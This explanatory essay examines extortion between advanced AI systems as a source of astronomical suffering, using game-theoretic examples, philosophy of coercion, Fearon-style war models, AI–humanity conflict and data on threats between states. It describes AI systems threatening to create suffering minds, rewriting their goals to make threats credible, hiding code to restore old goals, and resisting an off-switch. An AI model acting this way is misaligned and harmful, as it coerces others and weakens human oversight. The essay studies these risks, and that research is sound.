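# Threats and extortion among advanced AI systems as a lasting source of suffering

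## What an AI threat is and how carrying it out could cause suffering

Some AI safety researchers study what could happen if several powerful AI systems with different goals came into conflict, and one of their worries is extortion. One system demands something of another, threatens serious harm if the other refuses, and carries out the threat when it does. If the harm consists of suffering, and the threatening system controls the resources of a planet or more, the result could be an s-risk, short for suffering risk. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define this as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far more than has occurred in Earth's history. The threatening system doesn't have to want suffering for its own sake, because it uses suffering as a means of getting a concession.

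In a *threat*, one party (the *threatener*) announces that it will harm another (the *target*) unless the target complies. The harm is useful to the threatener only as pressure, so an AI system that seizes a rival's mines because it wants the ore is not making a threat. *Extortion* is the use of a threat to obtain a concession. An *executed threat* is one that the threatener carries out after the target fails to comply.

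A *disposition* is a stable tendency to act a certain way in a given type of situation. Three dispositions matter for threats, namely to make them, to carry them out after a refusal, and to yield to them. An AI system can have any one of these without the others. For example, one system might regularly make threats but drop them when refused, while another might yield to every threat and make none. A threat is carried out only if the threatener is disposed both to make threats and to follow through, and the target does not yield.

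These tendencies would matter less if people could always correct them later. *Lock-in* happens when a feature of the future becomes fixed so that nobody can change it. Sotala and Gloor describe an extreme case, a world stuck in conditions so bad that, among everybody who will ever live, unhappy lives outnumber happy ones. An executed threat need not go that far to be an s-risk, because severe suffering in a small fraction of a very large population could outweigh all the suffering in Earth's past. Lock-in still matters because an AI system that can never change how it bargains brings the same risk into every new conflict.

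### Threats, offers and warnings

The word "threat" has a longer history in philosophy than in AI safety, mostly in work on coercion. Scott Anderson's *Coercion*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the modern debate to a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick. In Anderson's simplified version of Nozick's account, P coerces Q into not doing A when all of the following hold. To keep Q from doing A, P tells Q that P will bring about some consequence that makes doing A worse for Q than not doing it. Q finds this credible and refrains, partly to make the consequence less likely.

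On this account, coercion requires that Q give way, so a failed attempt is not coercion. Kiener reports in *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that most theorists agree, though some define coercion as a technique, whether or not it works. Requiring success would exclude the most important case in AI conflict, because the harm comes from threats that fail. It is therefore better to start with the concept of a threat than with coercion.

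Not everything people call a threat fits the definition. Anderson's *Notes to Coercion* distinguishes "I'm going to kill you", which demands nothing, from "If you touch that, I'll slug you", which makes the harm depend on what the listener does. Only the conditional kind can extract a concession, while an unconditional announcement mostly gives the victim time to prepare.

Conditional threats have the same logical form as offers, though, which is "I will do this if and only if you do that." A robber who says "your money or your life" makes a threat, but a drug company could put the same proposal to a patient as an offer. Telling them apart requires a *baseline*, meaning what would have happened to the recipient without the proposal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the baseline with whichever branch of the proposal the recipient likes less. If that branch is worse than the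 baseline, the proposal is a threat, and otherwise it is an offer. The robber makes a threat because people who keep their wallets normally stay unharmed, and he says he will hurt those who do. A travel agent who says "no payment, no trip" makes an offer because people who don't buy a holiday normally don't get one.

A *warning* concerns harm that the speaker does not control. For example, one AI system might warn another that "the third system will attack you if you expand." The distinction also matters morally. Anderson argues in *On the Immorality of Threatening* that a credible bluff that one will harm someone is likely to be a different and worse wrong than a deliberately false warning about some other danger.

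People may disagree about whether a proposal is a threat because they disagree about what would have happened without it, or about which baseline to compare it with. In Nozick's best-known case, a slave owner beats his slave every morning for no reason connected with the slave's conduct. One day he proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does A. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, because the slave expects a beating anyway, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes the proposal a threat.

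Michael Gorr proposed that the recipient's preferences should always determine whether a proposal is a threat. Anderson objects that customers would prefer free electricity, so a utility company that cuts off people who do not pay would then be threatening them. Alan Wertheimer's influential account uses a moral baseline instead. On his account, a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than he ought to be, which often means that the proposer would violate his rights. This works well for ordinary legal cases but is less promising for dealings between AI systems, which may not agree on who has which rights.

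The definition of a threat as harm that is useless except as pressure uses a factual baseline, because it depends on whether the threatener would do the harm if it had nothing to gain from the target's response. Two systems with very different values could in principle agree on the answer. But the test gives an awkward result in the slave case. If the owner beats the slave for his own satisfaction and would go on doing so anyway, his proposal counts as an offer. An AI system could exploit this by starting the harm early, letting it become routine, and then demanding something in return for stopping. The philosopher David Zimmerman's work on coercive offers suggests a fix. He imagines an employer who offers starvation wages to someone stranded on an island, while preventing anyone from building a boat. For Zimmerman, the right baseline is how the stranded person would fare without the employer's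 interference. For AI systems, this would mean setting the baseline at a point before the threatener began to interfere.

Even then, the target has to know something about the threatener's motives. In an example from Anderson's notes, a passer-by demands an exorbitant fee to pull a drowning stranger from the water. The stranger hears the same words whatever the passer-by's motives are. If the passer-by would have helped for free had no fee been possible, he is holding back purely to apply pressure. If he would have walked on, he is making a very greedy offer.

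AI designers would face the practical problem of telling threats apart from ordinary bargaining and trade. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, discuss two agents who must divide $100 and get nothing if they cannot agree. An agent that refuses to accept less than $80 looks close to a blackmailer, but they ask how it differs from one that holds out for a reasonable $50, or from a barista who will not hand over a latte until the customer pays $3.95. A rule against giving in to blackmail must still allow ordinary purchases like the latte. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, also finds it quite difficult to separate threats from trade that benefits both sides, and suggests that detecting threats reliably with machine learning may be a critical problem for anyone trying to prevent the worst outcomes.

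### A threat in numbers

Suppose one AI system threatens another to get a concession. The concession would benefit the threatener by 10 and harm the target by 10. Carrying out the threat would harm the threatener by 1 and the target by 30. Each system's gains and losses are measured in units of its own goals.

The threatener first decides whether to make the threat. If it does not, both sides stay at 0. If it does, the target yields or refuses. If the target refuses, the threatener either carries out the threat or backs down.

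| Ending | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| The target yields | +10 | −10 |
| The target refuses and the threatener backs down | 0 | 0 |
| The target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat | −1 | −30 |

Both sides like the last ending least. What the target should do depends on how likely it thinks execution is. If it puts the probability at *p*, refusing costs it 30*p* on average and yielding costs it 10, so it does better to yield whenever *p* is above one third. (This leaves aside what yielding may do to the number of future threats.)

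Once the target has refused, the threatener loses 1 by carrying out the threat and gains nothing. A target that works this out will put *p* near zero and refuse, and a threatener that expects the refusal has little reason to make the threat. The threatener needs a *credible commitment*, a way of binding its own future conduct that others can verify and therefore believe. If it can bind itself to carry out the threat, the target is certain to lose 30 by refusing, which is 20 more than it would lose by yielding.

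Some targets may refuse even when the threatener is committed to carrying out its threat. If the target yields with probability *q*, the threatener's expected gain is 10*q* − (1 − *q*), which is positive when *q* exceeds one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. Suppose such a system makes a hundred threats of this size and fifteen of them work. It gains 150 from the concessions and loses 85 by carrying out the other threats, for a net gain of 65. Its targets lose 150 in concessions and 2,550 from the executed threats. The example leaves out retaliation and damage to the threatener's reputation, either of which could turn the net gain into a loss. Still, when a threatener loses little by inflicting harm, it can gain from extortion even if most of its threats fail.

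### Why the harm could be suffering

The 30 in the example could stand for anything. A threatener will look for whatever the target minds most relative to the effort and resources needed to bring it about. In Baumann's illustration, Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so Bob threatens to kill her unless she pays. If she had cared most about a painting, he would have threatened that instead. Baumann applies the same reasoning to an AI system that controls valuable resources and has learned what people want by observing them. Another system that wanted those resources could threaten to violate human preferences in whatever way was most effective, such as by killing people.

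An AI that cares about preventing suffering is therefore vulnerable to threats to create it. In *Suffering-focused AI safety*, Gloor (2016) listed three other ways an AI outside human control might cause suffering on a vast scale while pursuing something else: it might build worker programs that can suffer, simulate the evolution of sentient life for research, or go to war with other superintelligent systems it met in space. Sotala and Gloor added extortion in the 2017 paper. In their scenario, a superintelligence in conflict with an actor that disvalues suffering creates large numbers of suffering minds to extort that actor.

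The researcher Carl Shulman has suggested that if advanced civilizations can produce pleasure as efficiently as pain, even a weak leaning towards kindness would leave more pleasure than pain in the world. Sotala and Gloor accept that this makes an overall surplus of suffering less likely, but they add that a civilization with no taste for cruelty might still produce optimized suffering to extort those who want to prevent it.

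Carrying out a threat could cause suffering on a vast scale because computers could run enormous numbers of simulated minds. Sotala and Gloor cite one published estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds, and another that humanity could eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies. They consider the requirements for consciousness a major unknown, so it is unclear whether simulated minds can suffer at all. If suffering needs some rare kind of mental architecture, a threatener would find it harder to produce.

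Sotala and Gloor favour giving an AI a simple fallback goal that takes over if the main goal fails some safety check. They warn that if the fallback goal were to reduce suffering, other superintelligent systems would have an incentive to create large amounts of suffering to steer the AI. They also point to Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that designers never give the AI a full representation of human values, so that it lacks the information needed to work out which states people would find worse than death. They think this would also make suffering created by an extorter less likely. Baumann proposes giving the target a harmless extra goal, known as a surrogate goal, for threats to aim at.

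### Could an aligned AI do worse than a paperclip maximizer?

In *The Commitment Races problem*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) imagines that humanity succeeds in building an AI that shares its values, but that this AI then gets into all sorts of fights with systems that hold other values. "We'd wish we built a paperclip maximizer instead," he writes. A paperclip maximizer is the stock example of an AI with worthless goals. It wants as many paperclips as possible and would turn people into them if it could. Kokotajlo doesn't explain why we would prefer it, but targeted threats could be one reason. Enemies gain leverage over an AI by threatening what it values, so an AI that cares about minds gives them a reason to hurt minds, while a paperclip maximizer gives them a reason to destroy paperclips.

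He describes his claims as weakly held, and says that disastrous commitments are not the default outcome and that he is not certain the problem is a big one.

The remark depends on how likely an executed threat is and how bad it would be. Suppose a good future under an aligned AI is worth *V*, a future with a large executed threat is worth −*S*, and the paperclip future is worth 0. The aligned AI is then the worse bet if the chance of the executed threat exceeds *V*/(*V* + *S*). This threshold is one half if the bad future is as bad as the good one is good, and one in a hundred if it is 99 times as bad. People will disagree about the ratio of *S* to *V* for moral reasons. A classical utilitarian, on Sotala and Gloor's description, may treat 10^20 miserable lives as being as bad as 10^20 happy ones are good, while someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for torture would accept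 hardly any risk.

Zero is also too low an estimate of the suffering a paperclip maximizer would cause. It could build workers that suffer if they were useful, and it could make threats itself. In Sotala and Gloor's extortion scenario, the target disvalues suffering, and a system indifferent to suffering has no reason of its own to avoid creating it. Replacing an aligned AI with a paperclip maximizer therefore removes a target vulnerable to such threats but may add a ruthless threatener.

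A threat against a humane AI might not involve suffering, because such an AI would value many things and some of them may be easier to attack. Sotala and Gloor quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that every second of delay in settling space loses 10^14 potential lives. A threat to delay settlement could put enormous pressure on a utilitarian AI that took this figure literally, and carrying out the threat need not hurt anyone. The argument that threats would involve suffering is strongest for an AI that cares about suffering far more than about anything else, because no other threat would influence it as much.

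The amount of suffering also depends on how often threats are carried out. If the target yields, it loses 10 and nobody suffers. An AI with no rivals of comparable power has nobody to fear. Kokotajlo considers a related objection, that threats and costly fights are fairly rare in human society today. He replies that an AI can commit itself to something devastating just by altering its code, and that others will find its commitments easier to believe than a person's. Some AI systems may also be harder to retaliate against than people are, and may care less about their reputations. He adds that humans do make brutal threats, especially where no authority can stop them.

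These are good reasons to expect more threats, but weaker reasons to expect more of them to be carried out, because a target that fully believes a threat is also more likely to give in. Threats are likely to be carried out when the threatener has committed to following through and the target has committed to refusing. Kokotajlo mainly discusses the pressure on both sides to make these commitments early, before they know what the other has done. His remark holds up as a conditional claim that an aligned AI could turn out worse than a worthless one if the aligned AI has powerful rivals, suffering is the most effective thing to threaten it with, and both sides have made it hard for themselves to back down.

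### AI systems that rewrite their own goals

An AI system usually has reason to keep its goals, because it judges any proposed new goal by its current ones. A system that values paperclips, for example, will judge a new goal by how many paperclips it leads to, and will usually keep the old one. Miller and colleagues argue that this reasoning fails when other agents can see at least part of the system's goals and treat it differently because of them. In their crudest example, a villain with a brain scanner will shoot you, and then destroy everything you value, unless he sees your goals change. The scanner would detect pretending, so actually changing your goals serves even the goals you are giving up.

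Miller and colleagues describe a game in which an AI wants Alice to play "Nice" and threatens to punish her if she plays "Mean". Alice knows that punishing her after she has played Mean would waste resources, so she may not believe the threat. The AI would be better off if it could make itself dislike breaking its word and show Alice that it had done so. Miller and colleagues take the basic idea from Steve Omohundro, who suggested in 2008 that an AI might add a desire for revenge to its goals and show this to its opponents.

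A small change to the threatener's goals can make its threat credible. In the earlier example, suppose the threatener adds a penalty of 5 for backing down. If the target refuses, the threatener loses 1 by carrying out the threat and 5 by backing down, so it will carry out the threat, and a target that can inspect its goals will know that. If the target yields, the threatener gains 10 as measured by its old goals.

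The target can alter itself too. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI could deter blackmailers by publicly giving itself a strong aversion to paying them. With an added penalty of 25 for paying, the target loses 35 by yielding and at most 30 by refusing. A threatener that sees this in time will probably not threaten it. But if both systems have altered themselves before either has looked at the other, the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, leaving the threatener at −1 and the target at −30. Miller and colleagues give a version of this for the $100 game, where two agents who each insist on 80 per cent get nothing.

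Another proposed defence is for an AI to change its own goals. For example, a paperclip maximizer that expects enemies could make itself hate green paperclips. Enemies would then hurt it by making green paperclips, which is what it wanted before the change.

These arguments rest on simple games and thought experiments, and none of them is about suffering as such. The paper also says that one should be very uncertain about how an AI would alter itself to gain an advantage in negotiations. The weakest point in the argument is probably verification. An AI gains most if others believe it has changed when it has not, so the others will look for evidence that is hard to fake. Even a sincere change may not settle the matter, because the system could have hidden code that later restores its old goals, and might not remember hiding it.

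## Why capable agents would carry threats out

An executed threat leaves both sides worse off than a deal would have. In the earlier example, the threatener ends at −1 and the target at −30, when both could have stayed at 0. Even after refusing, the target could concede anything worth less than 30 to stop the harm, and both would be better off. Two very capable AI systems ought to notice this, so it isn't obvious why either would ever carry out a threat.

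Political scientists have the same puzzle about why rational states go to war instead of reaching a settlement. Fearon (1995) showed in *Rationalist explanations for war* that, under very broad conditions, there is some settlement that such states would all prefer to a risky and costly fight.

### When a threat pays

The earlier threshold of one in eleven is a case of a general rule. Call the threatener's gain from a concession *G* and its cost of carrying out the threat *C*. If it has bound itself to follow through and the target yields with probability *q*, it expects to gain *qG* − (1 − *q*)*C*, which is above zero when

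*q* > *C* / (*G* + *C*).

In the example, the threatener gains 10 from a concession (*G*) and loses 1 by carrying out a threat (*C*), so it breaks even with ten failures for every success. If *C* were equal to *G*, half of its threats would have to work for it to break even. If *C* were a hundredth of *G*, about one in a hundred would be enough.

The harm to the target is not part of this condition and matters to the threatener only because a worse threat is more likely to work. In the example, the target should yield if it thinks the chance of the threat being carried out is above one third. If the threatener raises the harm from 30 to 300, the target should yield at any chance above one in thirty. A threatener that others don't quite believe can therefore compensate by threatening something much worse, provided that inflicting it takes little extra effort or resources. If the target still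 refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the harm is ten times as great.

Threats can fail in many cases even when both sides follow these two thresholds. Suppose a threatener has seen one in five similar targets yield, so it makes the threat. The target has met many bluffers and puts the chance of execution at one in five, so it refuses. Both choices are sensible given what each side knows, but the threatener carries out the threat and the target loses 30.

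A threatener that has not bound itself might still follow through to protect its reputation. In the example, it loses 1 by carrying out a threat, and it recovers that loss on average if doing so raises one later target's chance of yielding by 1/11, or about nine percentage points. Among states, though, the evidence for this motive is weak. The University of Virginia reports that Todd Sechser, a political scientist there, found that following through "seems to carry few reputation benefits" and appears to damage reputation considerably.

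### Why agents miss a deal they would both prefer

Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* extends Fearon's work to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better. He calls a conflict costly if there was another outcome that everyone involved would have preferred. He argues that, apart from a few implausible edge cases, such conflicts between agents that maximize expected utility come from private information, an inability to commit to peace, or miscoordination.

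**Private information** means that one side knows something about its own strength or willingness to fight that the other does not. Suppose a threatener faces two kinds of target that it cannot tell apart. If it carries out its threat, it loses 1, while an ordinary target loses 30 and a hardy one loses 8. It can demand a large concession, which moves 10 from the target to the threatener, or a small one, which moves 7. All targets yield to the small demand, but hardy targets refuse the large one because they would lose less if the threat were carried out. If four in five targets are ordinary, the threatener gains 7 from each small demand and an average of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 1 = 7.8 from each large one. It therefore makes the large demand and carries out its threat against one in five targets on average. In those cases, both sides would have done better with the small concession, since the threatener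 would have gained 7 instead of losing 1 and the target would have lost 7 instead of 8.

Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* centres its model of threats between states on the same trade-off. His main illustration is the Soviet Union's campaign against Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted territory and bases to protect Leningrad, and his negotiators spent months trying to find out how much Finland would give up, at one point asking about islands on a map one by one. Finland refused, and the Soviet Union invaded. Finland eventually ceded more land than Stalin had first demanded, but the war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers. Sechser thinks Stalin might have asked for less had he foreseen these losses.

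**Inability to commit to peace** can cause a fight even when both sides know everything about each other. Clifton's example is a country that expects its neighbour to become much stronger. It might accept a promise of compensation for its weaker future position, but if the neighbour cannot bind itself to keep the promise, attacking now may look better. He also describes two countries that want the same indivisible holy site. They could draw lots for it, but the loser would have no reason to accept the result. Fearon treated indivisible prizes as a separate cause of war, but Powell (2006) argues that they are commitment problems, as in the holy site example, where a binding promise to honour the draw would settle the dispute.

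An agent that attacks a growing neighbour makes no demand and does the damage because it is useful, so the attack is not an executed threat. But an inability to commit can also make threats fail. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) point out in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that coercion needs a credible promise of restraint if the target complies, as well as a credible threat if it does not. Suppose the target in the running example is certain that the threatener will follow through, but also expects three more demands of the same size if it gives in. It then loses 40 in all by yielding and 30 by refusing, so it refuses. The threatener could have gained its 10 if it had been able to promise credibly that this was the last demand.

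**Miscoordination** happens when peaceful outcomes are available but the two sides don't settle on the same one. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head for each other and each wants the other to swerve. If each thinks the other is likely enough to swerve, both drive on. Similarly, a threatener may commit to following through and a target may commit to refusing, because each expects the other to give way. Clifton calls these incompatible commitments. Fearon's account excludes them because he assumes that agents reach an efficient equilibrium whenever one exists. (In an equilibrium, each side's strategy is the best reply to the other's.) Clifton assumes only that each agent does what is best given its beliefs, which may be wrong about what the other side has already decided.

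Clifton connects executed threats with two causes, private information and miscoordination. Spite and other conflict-prone preferences make all of these problems worse, because an agent that minds fighting less will accept fewer deals to avoid it. None of this makes conflict certain. *War Is in the Error Term*, an article on Fearon's explanations for war, argues that his conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and that whether a particular crisis ends in war is close to a coin toss. This is a reason to distrust confident predictions about any single conflict, whether between AI systems or between states.

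### Would readable code and binding treaties prevent conflict?

AI systems may be able to do two things that states cannot. A system could let a rival inspect a copy of it until the rival understood the system's commitments. Two systems could also build a joint successor whose goal was to carry out their treaty, which Clifton calls a "value handshake". If both abilities worked perfectly, they would remove much of the problem. Clifton cites a 2010 result by Kalai and colleagues about agents that have no secrets from one another. If such agents can make their commitments depend on each other's and can use a shared random draw, any efficient outcome that gives each agent more than it could guarantee itself can be an equilibrium.

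If agents can prove what they say, they may reveal their secrets voluntarily. In the example with two sorts of target, a hardy target gains from proving that it is hardy, because the threatener will then demand 7 instead of 10. Ordinary targets have nothing useful to prove, so the threatener can infer from their silence that they are ordinary. It demands 10 only from silent targets, everybody yields, and nobody gets hurt. Economists call this unraveling. With many grades of hardiness, the hardiest targets reveal themselves first, then the next hardiest, and so on down.

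Unraveling can break down if proving one thing also reveals another. For example, a system might have to reveal a secret weapon to prove its strength, and its rival could use that knowledge against it. Clifton suggests that the two could let copies of themselves inspect each other and report only what is needed to reach a bargain. A system could also reveal the secret only if its rival has first committed not to exploit it. He cites his work with Anthony DiGiovanni, which found that agents able to make such conditional disclosures always have an efficient equilibrium available.

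He gives several reasons why AI systems might fight anyway:

- **Pressure early in AI development.** The first powerful systems may be opaque to one another but able to design more transparent successors. If the redesign is slow and difficult, a system that attempts it could fall behind its rivals at a critical moment.
- **Missing capabilities.** Systems might be able to start destructive conflicts well before they can redesign themselves or understand an opponent's inner workings. During that period they may be little better than people at keeping promises and proving claims.
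- **Limits of computation.** The willingness of a large AI civilization to fight may depend on so many things that the only way to discover it is to run expensive simulations. It may also be hard to check that what the civilization has disclosed is the truth.

The first two describe a period that could end, although a disaster during it could still be permanent. The third could last forever. Miscoordination is a separate problem, because even perfectly transparent agents will sometimes have to commit themselves before they know what others have done.

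Transparency also gives extorters information they need, because a system that reveals its goals to a rival shows exactly which harms it most wants to avoid.

Better commitment can also increase losses before it reduces them. Clifton warns that more credible commitments could encourage agents to bind themselves to threats more often, with greater losses overall. He says internal modelling at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on s-risks, supports this, but he doesn't present the model.

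In the running example, suppose that a threatener has bound itself to follow through but can prove this only to some targets, and doesn't know in advance which ones will be able to check. Those who see the proof yield. The others refuse, because bluffers make so many unproven threats that ignoring such threats is usually right. The threatener then carries out its threat against those who refused.

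| Share of targets that can check the commitment | Threatener's expected gain from threatening | Does it threaten? | Chance that it carries out the threat | Target's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.45 | No | 0% | 0 |
| 20% | 1.2 | Yes | 80% | 26 |
| 50% | 4.5 | Yes | 50% | 20 |
| 100% | 10 | Yes | 0% | 10 |

When only 5 per cent of targets can check, threatening is unprofitable and no one does it. At 20 per cent, threats become profitable although most still fail, and this is the worst case in the table. The harm falls as the share rises further. At 100 per cent the threatener never has to carry out a threat, but the target still pays 10, so perfect credibility leaves the target worse off than at 5 per cent.

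The example leaves out the possible benefits of commitment. The same technology might let both systems sign a treaty against making threats, or let the threatener commit to making no further demands. Clifton considers it unclear whether better commitment and disclosure would reduce losses on balance. The table gives a reason to worry about partial progress in particular, which we should expect in the early years.

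### War between AI systems and humanity

Threats could also pass between AI systems and people. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's approach to AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically and are about as powerful as humanity. The last condition matters because, he says, bargaining models don't apply when one side is vastly stronger, just as people don't bargain with the ants they step on.

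In his model, two sides compete for resources worth 1 in total. War destroys part of the resources, and the winner takes the rest. If each side has an even chance of winning and war destroys a fifth of the resources, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting. Any division that gives both sides more than 0.4 is better for both than war.

This argument assumes that both sides agree on their chances of winning. If fighting would destroy a fifth of the resources and each side believes it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects fighting to leave it with 56 per cent of the original resources, and no division can give both of them that much. A deal becomes impossible only if their estimates add up to more than 125 per cent, so the two sides can be somewhat overconfident and still avoid fighting.

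Goldstein expects the two sides to disagree a good deal about their chances of winning. Nobody can translate scores on AI benchmarks into a chance of winning a war, and there are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. AI systems behave unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions, and they might analyse the same evidence differently from people and so reach different forecasts. He also worries that many people will see AI systems as docile tools and take victory for granted. If humanity is certain of winning, no deal is possible in the example above when the AI gives itself even a 26 per cent chance.

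His next concern is that AI systems may gain power quickly. Suppose there are two rounds, each with resources worth 1, and whoever wins a war in the first round keeps the 80 per cent that is left in both. Humanity would win with 90 per cent probability now but only 10 per cent in the second round. Fighting now is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 to humanity. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most everything in the first round and 0.28 in the second, because by then the AI can expect 0.72 from fighting and won't accept less. That totals 1.28, which is less than 1.44, so humanity attacks.

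A treaty giving humanity 1.6 and the AI 0.4 over the two rounds would be better for both, since the AI can expect only 0.16 from a war now. But humanity would still be owed 0.6 in the second round, and the AI would then do better to break the treaty and fight. Goldstein thinks sudden jumps in AI capability are especially dangerous, and cites later work by Fearon suggesting that rational agents can often avoid war by bargaining when power shifts gradually. Some of the most likely disputes would be about power. Accepting an off-switch, for instance, would weaken the AI in every later negotiation.

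Like the attack on a growing neighbour, such a war need not involve a threat. Goldstein's third concern is more about how bad an executed threat would be. Countries at war often hold back in some ways, for example by sparing cities or not using gas. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that such restraint depends on *focal points*, limits that both sides recognize without negotiating them. Goldstein models the choice as a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. A side can expect to do better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same.

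This confidence may be hard to establish between humans and AI systems. AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory that we could spare in return for them sparing ours, and their data centres may be in human cities. Two AI systems might more easily recognize limits that apply to both of them, but they could also differ from each other more than any two human armies do.

Goldstein's proposals include better measurement of AI capabilities, caps on their growth, and a territory for AI systems, perhaps in Antarctica, so that the two sides have a border to respect. He also revives the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal to publish a price list for military acts. Each human city might be matched to a cluster of computers that the AI would lose if it destroyed the city. Such a list might create a limit where none exists, but its items are threats, and it works only if the other side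 believes all of them.

### How often threats between states succeed

The best human data come from Sechser's *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (2011). He collected 210 episodes in which one state demanded that another change something and threatened military force if it refused. He left out threats between states already at war, threats against rebel groups, and cases where a state had already seized what it wanted. He counted a threat as successful if the target fully met the main demands.

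| Threats by | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All challengers | 87 of 210 | 41.4% |
| Challengers with higher military spending than the target | 59 of 163 | 36.2% |
| Challengers with lower military spending | 28 of 47 | 59.6% |
| Nuclear-armed challengers against non-nuclear targets | 6 of 33 | 18.2% |
| All other pairings | 81 of 177 | 45.8% |
| Challengers that mobilized troops or made a show of force | 81 of 162 | 50.0% |
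| Challengers that did not | 6 of 48 | 12.5% |

Most threats failed, but enough succeeded to make threatening worthwhile in principle. By the formula above, a threatener that succeeds 41.4 per cent of the time and always follows through gains on average if it loses less from carrying out a threat than about 70 per cent of what a concession is worth. States usually lose a great deal in wars, but an AI system that could inflict harm with little loss to itself would be far below that limit.

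The success rate falls under a stricter definition. *Standoffs*, a book chapter on nuclear weapons in crisis bargaining, uses the same data but counts a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger used no force. A little over 30 per cent of threats meet that standard. Comparing the two figures suggests that in around a tenth of cases the target complied fully, but only after the challenger used some force.

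Failed threats had very different outcomes. In 1990 Iraq rejected the demand to leave Kuwait, and the United States and its allies drove its army out. In 1979 Iran's revolutionary government refused to release the American embassy hostages. The American threat of force faded, and Iran released them in 1981 for other reasons. Czechoslovakia gave in to the Soviet Union in 1968 after minor combat. Sechser recorded for each case whether the challenger used force and whether at least 100 people died on the target's side, but his article reports how often threats succeeded and not how often states carried out the ones that failed. The data are therefore much more useful for estimating *q* than for estimating how often states carry out threats.

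Surprisingly, stronger states did worse. Sechser's bargaining model offers an explanation that matches the example with ordinary and hardy targets: powerful states are tempted to demand more, and larger demands fail more often. The model also predicts that threats against determined targets succeed more often, because challengers ask less of them. If this holds for AI systems, greater capability alone would not make them less likely to end up carrying out their threats.

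Simple comparisons like those in the table can mislead, however, because states choose when to make threats. Fearon (2002) shows how this can reverse the expected pattern. The threats that defenders make once a crisis has begun should fail most often when they are most credible, because challengers who would have been deterred never started the crisis. *Standoffs* checks for a similar distortion in the nuclear cases. If nuclear states had chosen harder disputes, their low success rate would be weak evidence about their weapons, but only 51 per cent of their demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72 per cent for other states. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, are somewhat more positive about nuclear threats, although they too find a success rate of only 30 per cent.

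The larger difficulty in applying these numbers to AI is that many of the threateners stood to gain from using force. When the Soviet Union attacked Finland, for example, it took the land it had been asking for. Such gains make carrying out a threat much more attractive than in the running example, where the threatener only loses by it.

Nuclear threats come closer to the kind of extortion that worries AI researchers, because a nuclear strike can cause great pain but is a poor way to capture anything intact. *Standoffs* argues that such threats rarely convince anybody. A state that used nuclear weapons to win a concession could expect sanctions, isolation and new enemies, which the concession is seldom worth. In the formula, *C* is far larger than *G*, and leaders have no reliable way to commit themselves to accepting *C*. Of the six successes by nuclear states against non-nuclear ones, only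 the Soviet threat against France in 1956 plausibly invoked nuclear weapons. This is good evidence that the power to do enormous harm is not enough for extortion. It is less reassuring about AI systems that could do the harm with little effort, had few allies to lose and could prove that they would follow through, since they would lack most of what holds states back.

The behaviour of targets may carry over better to AI systems. *Goliath's Curse*, a study of threats by strong states against weak ones, argues that targets worry about the reputation they would get by giving in. Challengers could offset this worry with smaller demands or side payments, but strong ones tend to misjudge how much is needed. Sechser (2018), in *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, tested a related idea on more than 200 threats and found evidence that states give in more readily when they do not expect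 further challenges. An AI system that might last a thousand years and meet the same rival many times would find it hard to persuade anyone that its current demand is its last.

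## How an agent can respond to threats

An agent can decide in advance how it will respond to threats. It might yield whenever refusing would be worse for it, always refuse, or yield with a fixed probability. Its choice affects how many threats others make and how much harm those threats cause.

Suppose 100 systems could each make the threat from the running example and commit to carrying it out. The target loses 10 each time it yields and 30 each time it refuses.

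### Yielding whenever it is cheaper

A target that always chooses the smaller loss gives in to all 100 systems. Nobody has to carry out a threat, which is an advantage for anyone worried about suffering. But threatening this target always benefits the threatener, so all 100 systems do it and the target loses 1,000.

The true loss would probably be larger. A threatener that knows the policy can demand anything that would leave the target less than 30 worse off, and more if it threatens something worse. *Factors of extortion scenarios* argues that the strongest effect of giving in is to encourage others to extort the same target, which may be why many people feel so strongly that one shouldn't give in. Ordinary bargaining doesn't have this drawback, because a successful trade gives nobody a reason to harm you.

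An agent that refuses whenever it thinks the threatener is probably bluffing will sometimes be wrong, and some threateners will carry out their threats against it.

### Never yielding

If all 100 systems know that a target never yields, none of them gains by threatening it, and it loses nothing. If 10 of them don't know this and commit to carrying out their threats, the target loses 300, much less than the 1,000 it would lose by yielding to all 100. If 50 commit, it loses 1,500. Refusing every threat is therefore better for the target than yielding to every threat as long as fewer than a third of the systems commit anyway.

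That comparison uses the target's own units. In the case with 10 uninformed threateners, refusing leaves the target 700 units better off than yielding, but the threateners carry out all ten threats, whereas they would have carried out none if the target had yielded. An AI that cares less about suffering than we do might be right, by its own values, to refuse, even though this would cause ten disasters that we would have yielded to prevent.

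The target also needs a reputation of its own. If threateners can't tell targets apart and 90 per cent of targets never yield, making threats is still slightly worthwhile, because threats break even when one in eleven succeeds. A few targets that yield are therefore enough to sustain extortion against all the others.

### Why a rational agent might refuse

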